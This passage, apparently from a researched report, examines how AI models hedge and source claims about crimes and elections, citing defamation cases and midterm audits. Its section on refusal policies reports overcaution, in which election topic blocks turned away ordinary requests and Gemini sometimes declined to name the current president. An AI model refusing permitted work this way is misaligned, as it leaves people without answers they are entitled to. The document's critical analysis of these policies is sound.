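Suppose an assistant's claims about arrests sound 90% sure but are right 70% of the time. With w = 1 and b = −1.35, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 2.3:1, which is 70%. The system would then choose a phrase its list associates with 70%.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models, using multiple-choice, reading-comprehension and short-answer questions. The largest improvements were 58% in calibration and 66% in their surprise score, both on the kind of questions used to fit the adjustment. A developer could fit a separate adjustment for crime, where the assistant may be more overconfident, and still use the same list of phrases for every topic.

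### Why a hedge should mean the same thing on every topic

Hedging by topic changes what the phrases mean without changing the assistant's confidence, so users have to relearn them for each subject. If "I think" means 70% on films and 95% on elections, someone used to the film answers will think a well-supported registration deadline is less certain than it is. Testers can also be misled. If half the "I think" answers are about films and half are about elections, those answers are right 82.5% of the time overall, so a tester who pooled the two topics could conclude that the phrase means about 80%, which is wrong for both.

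Extra hedging on elections also leaves the assistant with fewer ways to express real doubt. If it says "I think" about elections when it is 95% sure, it needs a weaker phrase for a deadline it is 70% sure of, and a still weaker one for 50%. Voters would have to tell these phrases apart, but Kent's colleagues disagreed about what a single phrase meant even after they had all agreed to print it.

Voters ought to double-check a registration deadline even when the assistant is 95% sure of it. The assistant can tell them so directly instead of adding hedges as a nudge: "Registration closes on October 5, according to the state election office. If you plan to wait until the last day, it's worth checking its site again, because you could lose your vote if the date changes." The voter learns how good the evidence is and why to check it, and "I think" keeps its usual meaning.

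Attribution can add caution in the same way. "The *Herald* reports that prosecutors charged him on Tuesday, but the court's website does not list a case" contains no "probably" or "I think", but it shows the reader where the doubt comes from and which records might resolve it. In a similar example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI approves of an answer that cites "reports suggesting" a reason and notes that neither company has confirmed it. It rejects an answer that states the reason as fact and one that says only that the reason is hard to know.

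Attribution also changes the claim the assistant has to support. An assistant may be only 50% sure that prosecutors have charged a man but 99% sure that the sheriff announced his arrest. It can report the announcement without lowering its standard for the charge. But readers may assume that he was charged, so the assistant should add that it has not found a charge.

Attribution can make a rumour from a weak source look credible. "Reports suggest he took the money" could refer to a court filing or to one anonymous post. Libel law generally treats anyone who repeats an accusation as having made it, even if they name their source, but it makes an exception for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings such as trials. An assistant helps readers judge an accusation when it names the source and explains how the source could know.

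### What hedging a true claim costs

OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging a true claim therefore makes the answer worse. In one example, a user asks for a well-known string of characters that the model has memorised. Giving the string plainly is fine, but adding "If I remember correctly" to the right answer counts as a minor flaw.

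The ranking does not include the size of each gap, and that determines when a hedge is worthwhile. With b, c and p as in the threshold formula, let a hedged right answer be worth h and a hedged wrong one do harm k. If silence is worth 0, then

a hedged answer beats silence when p ≥ k / (h + k)

a plain answer beats a hedged one when p ≥ (c − k) / ((b − h) + (c − k))

The table uses the earlier illustrative values for plain answers and adds values for hedged ones.

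| Question | Plain right | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Plain wrong | Confidence at which hedging is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's release year | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1 | 38% to 71% |
| Registration deadline | 10 | 9 | −5 | −30 | 36% to 96% |
| Criminal charge | 5 | 4 | −40 | −45 | Never |

A hedge prevents most of the harm from a wrong deadline, because the voter has a strong reason to check the date, but little of the harm from a false accusation, because the neighbour may repeat it and leave out the "I think". With these values, the assistant should state a charge plainly if its confidence is above 90% and say nothing about the charge if its confidence is lower.

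This is a problem for OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. The advice works when the person who hears the doubt can act on it and would be the one harmed by a mistake. When a mistake would hurt someone else, hedging is a poor substitute for checking the claim or reporting only what the evidence supports.

### Distinctions that a careful answer keeps

Most crime stories pass through several stages, and an assistant can often replace a vague hedge with the right verb.

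| Stage | What has happened | Careful wording | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Police think he may have done it | "Police have named him as a suspect." | Naming someone whom only social media users suspect |
| Arrested | Police have taken him into custody | "Deputies arrested him on Tuesday." | "He faces charges." |
| Charged | Prosecutors have formally accused him | "Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he is awaiting trial." | "He committed fraud." |
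| Convicted | He pleaded guilty or a court found him guilty | "A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024." | "He allegedly committed fraud." |
| Acquitted | A court found him not guilty | "A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2024." | Mentioning the charge but not the verdict |

Old reports cause mistakes because newspapers often give an arrest more coverage than the end of the case. A search may turn up ten stories about an arrest in 2021 and none about prosecutors dropping the charges in 2022. An assistant that finds only the arrest should give the date of the arrest and say it could not find the outcome.

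The difference between an allegation and a finding matters just as much in civil cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of selling unregistered crypto tokens and misleading investors. A judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud claims undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), he has sued Google and X over AI answers that cited a federal court ruling as a finding of fraud.

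"He may have committed fraud, according to a federal court" would still be wrong, because it hedges a ruling that the court never made. An accurate answer needs no hedge: "The SEC accused him of fraud. A court found that he had failed to register the tokens, and he settled the case without admitting wrongdoing."

An assistant can also describe a case accurately but attach it to the wrong person. The Volokh Conspiracy contrasts Grybniak's lawsuits with an earlier one, *Battle v. Microsoft*, over an AI answer that merged material about two people with similar names. To avoid this, an assistant should match a second detail, such as age, home town or employer, before linking a court record to the person in the question. If it can't, it should say the record may belong to someone else.

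### Four false reports

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false material. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer repeated the claims, but noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model.

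Holmen's case shows why details are poor evidence of truth. A neighbour who recognised the town and the three sons would have had more reason to believe the murder story. Adding "I think" would have done little to help Holmen, but a search for news reports or court records of the murders would have found none.

In September 2024, staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, found that Google's AI Overview was falsely telling people that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), quotes the text, which began "According to recent news reports" and described the supposed misconduct as "allegations". Google listed four sources, including a news story about a real lawsuit against other solar firms. Wolf River Electric argues that none of the four supported the claim. The attorney general's announcement named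 ten parties, and Wolf River was not among them.

This had the attribution, links and word "allegations" of careful reporting, but they are only useful if someone made the allegations. According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit. The company estimated its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. No court has yet ruled on whether Google is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

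James Keene has made a similar complaint about false attribution. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story, in which he befriends a prisoner to get a confession, so Google's software may have confused the two men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that the false statements had continued into late September.

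In December 2024, Apple's AI summarised several BBC News alerts on users' phones. One part of the summary read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Prosecutors had charged Mangione with murdering the head of an American health insurer. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts in January 2025. It brought them back later that year with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

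The false report appeared under the BBC's name, though the BBC had not made the error. Readers who trusted the BBC had more reason to believe the report than if Apple had published it under its own name. An assistant that attributes a claim therefore has to check that the source made it, as well as whether the source is reliable.

After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, who had done it. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok identified the wrong person before the authorities had released a name. Grok later acknowledged the mistake, but that person's name and face were already spreading. Prosecutors charged a different man, Tyler Robinson.

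In the first hours after an attack, hundreds of people may repeat one mistaken guess, so the number of posts naming someone is weak evidence. The useful answer at that stage is "Police have not named a suspect". This is accurate, needs no hedge, and gives the public a reason to doubt the names they see elsewhere.

### What a general disclaimer can and cannot do

Assistants usually carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but readers can't use it to work out which answers to doubt. Suppose 2% of an assistant's claims about criminal cases are wrong, and the same notice appears under all of them, right or wrong. A reader who takes the notice seriously should still be 98% sure of each claim, including the false ones. The notice also tends to disappear when someone copies the answer into a message or repeats it at work.

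Companies have nevertheless used disclaimers in court, most successfully in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he could not recover damages.

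The first of those reasons depended heavily on who the reader was. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he was also on the board of the foundation involved in the lawsuit and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT told him it could not open the link he had sent and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. These warnings went beyond a standing notice and gave him a specific reason to distrust that answer. A neighbour who asks about an arrested man would usually have neither Riehl's knowledge nor his access to the facts.

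Goldman observes that if ordinary disclaimers were enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*, adds that disclaimers may count for less as assistants improve, because people will rely on the answers anyway. As an assistant becomes more accurate, each remaining error can do more damage to the person it names, because readers have better reason to believe it.

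Other judges have so far been less willing to accept the argument. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over AI answers that, among other things, falsely gave him a criminal record and accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, explaining that the court did not yet know what Google's disclaimers contained, how prominent they were or which users had seen them (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). In *Walters*, by contrast, the judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he had warned Google about false answers before the ones in the lawsuit appeared, which may make a disclaimer a weaker defence. The decision lets him try to prove his case, and Google can raise its disclaimers again.

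A court in Munich went further in a case about two publishers. Google's search box suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for them, and people who did so saw an AI Overview saying the publishers were known for dubious practices. The software had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. Google argued that most users know not to trust AI blindly (PC Gamer, *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted*), but the court still held it responsible. The ruling is preliminary and imposes a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026), and Google has said it will appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

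These cases concern when a company must pay or remove a claim, not whether a warning protects the person named. Walters lost partly because Riehl, the only reader, disbelieved the answer, so the falsehood did Walters no damage. If Riehl had believed it and told the foundation's donors, the same disclaimer could have helped OpenAI in court without protecting Walters's reputation.

### When hedging is the error

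An assistant that put "allegedly" in front of every crime would mislead people about crimes that courts have already judged. In 2021, a jury convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin of murdering George Floyd. Saying that Chauvin "allegedly" murdered Floyd implies that the trial has not happened or did not settle the matter.

The losses from hedging add up when the evidence is good. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about convictions from court records and gets 998 right. By the values for the criminal charge in the table above, hedging a right answer loses 1 and hedging a wrong one saves 5. Hedging every answer would therefore lose 998 and save 10. The assistant would do better to try to find the two errors.

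Hedging about documented abuses of power does further harm by helping those responsible. OpenAI uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests as an example. It wants a model to call the event a massacre and mention that China censors discussion of it, and it counts an answer that describes only the square's "cultural and historical significance" as a failure. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The same reasoning applies to facts. If an inquiry has published the orders a minister signed, writing "critics say the minister approved the arrests" presents a documented act as opinion.

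False balance often comes from treating a denial as equal to the evidence against it. An assistant should usually report that a convicted mayor maintains his innocence and has appealed, since both are true and the appeal could change the outcome. But it can say this in a separate sentence, without hedging the verdict. It should also separate proven claims from unproven ones: "A jury convicted the mayor of taking one bribe. Prosecutors have accused him of taking nine others, which he denies." If the assistant uses "allegedly", it should apply the word only to the other nine, because no court has ruled on them.

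Courts make mistakes, but a general hedge like "allegedly" is a poor way to account for them. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft and similar crimes using evidence from faulty accounting software. Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions in 2024, so an assistant that relied on the original news reports today would call innocent people thieves. In 2010, "allegedly" would have given a reader very little information. An assistant would have done better to report the conviction with its date and add that other sub-postmasters were disputing the software's figures, as *Computer Weekly* had reported in 2009.

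## Sourcing, with elections as the test

To look up a registration deadline, an assistant has to decide to search, write a query, choose among the pages it finds, extract the right date and cite the page. It can go wrong at any of these steps. If it chooses last year's page, it can read the page correctly, cite it accurately and still make someone miss the deadline.

### A test on same-day news

The most detailed evidence on where these steps fail comes from news, not elections. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on stories the BBC had published the same day. For two weeks in February 2026, they had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the BBC's news in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation,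 and every chatbot had web search switched on. On average, the chatbots answered 88% of the 2,100 questions correctly, from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The multiple-choice format made the task easier. When the researchers ran the test both ways on one day in April, the chatbots got 87% right with options to choose from and about 70% without them. Someone asking about a deadline won't supply five possible dates, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

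Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of how each kind of mistake could affect an answer about a registration deadline.

| Cause | Share of errors | The same mistake about a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing useful | 38.8% | Finds no page for the voter's state and guesses |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% | Takes the date from an article about the last election |
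| Gave the answer in the wrong format | 9.2% | Mostly a product of the test |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning | 8.2% | Counts back 30 days from Election Day and ignores the date on the page |
| Linked the fact to the wrong person, group or place | 4.5% | Gives a neighbouring state's deadline |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% | Takes the postal deadline for the online one |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% | Gives the deadline for the spring primary |
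| Dropped a qualifier | 1.5% | Treats a proposed deadline as law |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, and both concern finding the evidence. Their share rises to 79% if we exclude formatting mistakes, such as when GPT-5 explained that option D was right and then selected A. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the chatbots clearly had much more trouble finding the right source than understanding it.

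Some of the errors may be disagreements between sources. When asked for the average viewership of the TV series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated about 5 million from figures for each season. The BBC had reported about 6 million, so the answer counted as wrong. A registration deadline, by contrast, has one official answer, so a source that gives a different date is more likely to be mistaken.

### Deciding whether to search

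Models do much worse on recent events when they answer from memory. With search switched off, they got 51–61% of the US and Canadian questions right, a drop of 31 to 46 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Registration rules change less often than the news, but answers from memory can't reflect changes a state has made since the model's training ended.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of this first step, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. On 600 prompts, that would leave about 48 and 30 answers from memory. Those answers may be harmless if they explain what a midterm election is, but not if they list the candidates. Anthropic doesn't say which questions the models answered without searching.

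The test may also have been easier than real use. All three sample prompts that Anthropic published mention the 2026 midterms, which is a strong clue that the model needs recent information. A voter might leave out that clue and just ask, "Can I still register?"

Anthropic has a backup that works whether or not the model searches. When someone using Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, the site displays a banner. For the midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works, which also supplies OpenAI. A voter who clicks on it can find the right deadline even if Claude gave the wrong one.

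Sonnet 4.6 had the higher search rate, but Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that it gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of general election questions in English in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the audit accessed most models through programming interfaces, where Sonnet may have searched less often.

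### Writing the query

A good query for a registration deadline includes the state, the year and the method of registering. If the user mentions none of these, the assistant has to ask or guess. Researchers usually see only the answer and its citations, so Suzgun and colleagues couldn't tell how often bad queries, rather than the search engine, kept a chatbot from finding anything useful.

The assistant's search queries can also repeat the user's mistakes. A user who asks "What is he charged with?" assumes that prosecutors have charged the arrested man. If they haven't, a search for his name and "charges" may turn up somebody else's case.

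To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, the researchers put a false detail into each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news. One question asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from a different organisation, so the right response was to say there was not enough information to answer. Four chatbots that got 88–96% of ordinary questions right scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

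Assistants handle familiar election myths far better. Greenwood reports that 91% of English answers in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues rebutted misleading questions, such as one about how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. One likely reason is that journalists and officials have corrected these claims many times, so corrections are easy to find, while probably nobody has published a correction of one voter's mistaken belief about a county deadline.

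### Choosing sources

A search may return the right answer next to several wrong ones. Asked about the budget per episode of *Heated Rivalry*, a Canadian television drama, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found reports of "less than $5 million" and one of about $3.6 million. It chose C$3.6 million because that figure looked more specific. But the BBC's article gave $3.6 million as the US dollar equivalent of C$5 million. This mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an assistant that prefers precise-looking figures could get a deadline wrong in the same way.

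Outdated pages cause similar problems. Greenwood notes that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. November 4 was Election Day in 2025, so the model may have used the previous year's date.

The user's language also affects which sources an assistant finds. All six chatbots in the news test did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but a model found 10–12% on an English-language site and answered 10%. The researchers sent every question from American servers, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

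Spanish-speaking voters in the United States face a similar problem. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 55% of Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete, compared with 29% of English ones. In a second audit, which covered seven AI platforms, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the American group that commissioned the second audit.

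For a registration deadline, the best source is usually the state's election office, but assistants often fail to mention it. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of all links and was the main source for questions about candidates. ChatGPT left candidates out in nearly 90% of its answers about who was running for governor.

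Gardner found that local and regional news made up 17% of citations, national news 10.8%, social media 6% and campaign websites 4.6%. By October, the platforms had cut back on social media so sharply that they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

The sources changed more when the researchers asked about attacks on candidates. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets to 8.3%. The shift may be reasonable, since a local paper is more likely than an encyclopaedia to have investigated an accusation. But these questions covered only attacks on Democratic candidates, so the pattern may differ for Republicans.

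Assistants can't always use the source they should, because some publishers restrict access. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against an AI company that ignored the restriction. In the news test, Claude cited the BBC in none of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Grok 4 in 28.5%. Suzgun and colleagues think these gaps partly reflect how far each company complies with the restrictions. An assistant whose company respects a publisher's wishes may therefore have to rely on second-hand accounts of that publisher's reporting.

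### When every source repeats the same falsehood

In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing survey results for midterm races. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found Wedgewood's figures in 869 AI answers about 15 races. None cited Wedgewood's own website, and most cited poll aggregators, which are sites that collect results from many pollsters. In the answers about Georgia that the researchers reviewed, no assistant questioned the pollster.

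Requiring a second source would not have solved this problem. The group lists eight aggregators and how many of the 869 answers cited each one. By those counts, answers that cited any of the eight cited 2.3 of them on average. Every site was repeating the same invented figures, but to a voter the multiple citations looked like independent confirmation.

An assistant could have avoided the mistake by tracing the poll to its origin and checking the firm's record. That is a lot to expect, since professional aggregators and The New York Times had also included the polls. But it could at least have said that the result came from a new pollster with no track record. Similarly, if ten websites report that prosecutors have charged a man, an assistant should check whether they all rely on the same local story.

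Copilot repeated the false figures in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258, Claude in 147 and Gemini in 13.

### Reading and citing the page

Chatbots rarely misread the right source once they had found it, but they sometimes overrode it with their own reasoning. After a school shooting in British Columbia, the BBC reported that a town councillor had waited until after 5 p.m. to learn that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro instead answered 3:30 p.m., which it calculated by adding the length of the school's lockdown, reported as "more than two hours", to the time of the attack. The calculation was plausible, but no source gave that as the time he heard the news. Overriding the evidence accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% of the other chatbots'.

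Some of the rarer mistakes could do more harm on civic questions than in ordinary news. If an assistant overlooks the word "proposed", it may give voters a deadline that the legislature never adopted. If it confuses two people with similar names, it may report the wrong person's arrest. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents a test of how chatbots handle news, describes a similar mix-up of names. Claude credited two quotations to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

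Citations let users check an answer, but how often a chatbot cites pages is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers to the news questions and got 85% of them right. Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 85% of its answers but got 94% right. Across all six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy, though six chatbots are too few to rule one out.

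Good sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Forum AI gave Claude the highest average score for source quality of the four chatbots it tested, but found at least one factual error in 41% of Claude's answers.

### What the midterm audits found

Forum AI is a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. For NewsBench, it gave 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. On finance and markets, the rate was 43% for Claude and 37% for Grok. The launch post gives no separate rate for breaking news.

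Election answers did somewhat worse than average. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that nearly 36% of them contained a factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company would welcome a chance to review the data, and that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views even-handedly. The statement addresses Forum AI's findings about bias but does not explain the error rate. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment.

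The other audits of midterm answers found very different rates, partly because they counted different faults.

| Audit | Fault counted | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Gardner, October voting questions | A mistake that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, general questions in English | Inaccurate or outdated information | About 12% |
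| Gardner, October voting questions | An inaccurate or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, general questions in English | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear information | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A factual error, bias or a poor choice of source | 90% |

In two of these audits, similar shares of answers were inaccurate or outdated (about 12% and 13.9%), although the researchers used different questions and a different mix of assistants. Roughly one in eight is therefore a reasonable estimate of that share for voting questions in the months before the midterms. The figures from Innovating for the Public Good are provisional because it planned a final report for November with more than 300,000 answers, about twice as many as in its October report.

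Answer quality varies widely between assistants. On voting questions, Gardner reports faulty or outdated information in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% for Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. If most voters use one of the better assistants, the typical voter sees fewer errors than the average across assistants.

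ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude in all three midterm audits that compared them, but GPT-5 did worse than Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the BBC questions. OpenAI's link to official deadlines may have helped ChatGPT on voting questions, though it can't explain ChatGPT's lead on NewsBench's other subjects. The audits also tested different versions of each model, so an assistant's score on one kind of question at one date is weak evidence of how it would score on other kinds of questions or at other dates.

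### Why the error rates differ

Longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose each factual claim an assistant makes has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with three claims then has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 33% chance. Forum AI counts every answer with at least one error, and its broad questions about politics probably get longer answers than a question about a deadline would. A 36% error rate on such questions doesn't mean assistants give the wrong deadline 36% of the time.

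Researchers also disagree about whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong. The 0% in the States United study excludes incomplete lists of candidates, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues grouped incomplete answers with false ones. Both choices are defensible. A missing link is a minor fault if a voter asks when registration closes and gets the correct date, but an answer that gives the online deadline and omits an earlier one for postal registration could lead someone to miss the chance to vote. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) warned that many partly correct answers could together frustrate voters into giving up.

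The choice of assistants also matters. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google's AI, and models from the same two companies were the most accurate in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that the second round covered three states, down from six in the first. Between the rounds, Google stopped writing summaries for election searches in private browsing mode and began showing only links. Part of Google's improvement from 6.9% to 0% may come from writing fewer answers, since a list of links contains little that testers could mark as false.

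Forum AI graded the answers with an AI system that agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so some of the errors it reported may not exist. But it reported errors in only about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so it wrongly marked at most that share. Unless it wrongly marked the other chatbots' answers much more often, such mistakes explain only a small part of their 25–43% error rates.

Each organisation also had its own reasons for running a test. States United works with state election officials and treats links to their websites as an especially important measure. Forum AI wants a role as an independent judge of AI companies, and Anthropic was testing its own product. This may have influenced what each group chose to count, though it doesn't make the results false.

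Answers can also vary between users and from one day to the next. MIT researchers studying this variation told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). The one-in-eight estimate describes the tests better than it predicts what any particular voter will see.

### Elections compared with entertainment

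None of these audits shows that assistants check more carefully on elections than on entertainment. Three of them, along with Anthropic's test, covered only elections, so they can't be used to compare topics. Forum AI covered many subjects but published error rates, not search rates. Suzgun and colleagues included questions about television but switched search on for every question and told the chatbots to cite any sources they used.

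Forum AI's higher error rate on elections doesn't show how careful assistants are, because election questions may be harder. An assistant could do twice as much checking on them and still make more mistakes.

The evidence that companies treat elections differently is better. Anthropic displays a banner, OpenAI supplies official deadlines and Google replaces some summaries with links. But people wrote these rules for one topic. They don't show that a model identifies when an error would be harmful, and they would not help with the criminal charge.

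Even a higher search rate on elections would be hard to interpret. Election details change every cycle, while a film's release year stays the same, so a model that ignored the stakes and searched only when its information might be out of date would still search more often on elections. A fairer comparison would use facts that are equally new and equally hard to find, such as a voter registration deadline and a film release date that both changed last week. If the model looked at more pages for the deadline, or went to the official source more often, that would be some evidence that it was responding to the stakes.

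## Refusing and redirecting questions

If about one in eight answers to voting questions is inaccurate or out of date, a company may decide that its assistant shouldn't answer them at all. This would protect some voters from errors but deny correct answers to the rest. Google took roughly this approach in 2024. Since then, the largest companies have mostly let their assistants answer election questions, added links to official sources, and refused only to tell people which way to vote.

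### Four policies

Companies use the word "safeguards" for several policies that affect voters quite differently.

| Policy | Reply to "When does registration close?" | Reply to "Who should I vote for?" |
|---|---|---|
| Block the topic | "I can't help with elections." | "I can't help with elections." |
| Redirect to an official source | "Your state election office lists the deadline." | "Your county publishes a voter guide." |
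| Answer with a link beside the answer | "October 5. You can confirm it on the state's site." | An answer, with links |
| Decline only to recommend a candidate | "October 5." | "I can compare them, but I won't choose for you." |

An assistant can combine the last two, as ChatGPT and Claude now generally do.

A topic block can exclude far more requests than its designers intended. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people's political conversations with chatbots covered taxes, courts, state services and diplomacy as well as parties. Seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' turns in these conversations. A block on politics meant to stop questions about candidates would therefore also turn away people who need help with a form for a public programme.

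Narrower blocks can also stop an assistant from answering basic factual questions. TechCrunch reported in March 2025, four months after the US presidential election, that Gemini sometimes refused to name the current president.

### How the companies changed course

In early 2024, election officials and researchers tested five language models. PBS News' *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* describes models sending voters to polling places that did not exist. In March, Google began restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer. Gemini instead replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested trying Google Search. Google extended the restrictions to its AI search summaries in August.

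OpenAI chose to redirect election questions to other sources. It reported that in the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT sent people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site run by state officials, in about 1 million replies. OpenAI also reported that on Election Day and the day after, ChatGPT gave about 2 million replies telling people who asked for results to check news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. These figures count replies and don't measure how many people followed the advice.

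A redirect can be more cautious than it needs to be. When KSL, a Utah broadcaster, asked who was running to replace Senator Mitt Romney, ChatGPT named no candidates and suggested news sources and the website of the lieutenant governor, who oversees the state's elections. In a later test, Meta AI gave a detailed, correct answer that cited Politico and the AP.

By 2026, OpenAI had largely replaced these redirects with answers. ChatGPT now displays the AP's live vote counts itself once polls close, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's replies include voting information from Democracy Works across languages, with links to official sources. Anthropic has shown election banners since 2024. Its sample banner for the midterms warned that Claude's information might be out of date (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

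Google's election policy varies by product. Bernard found in June 2026 that Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google Search, responded to election questions, while the default search page still left out AI content. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok.

Anthropic also tries to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same topic. It tested its models on 300 harmful election requests, such as to write misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as to create campaign material. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Without the legitimate requests, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

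### When a link is better than an answer

Whether to redirect depends on how accurate the assistant is and how many people follow the link. In the earlier registration deadline example, a right date has an illustrative value of 10, a wrong date −30 and no date −4. If the assistant is right seven times in eight, its answers average 5. A redirect without an answer matches that average only if 64% of voters follow the link and find the date. If the assistant is right just three times in four, its answers average zero, and redirecting is better if at least 29% of voters do so.

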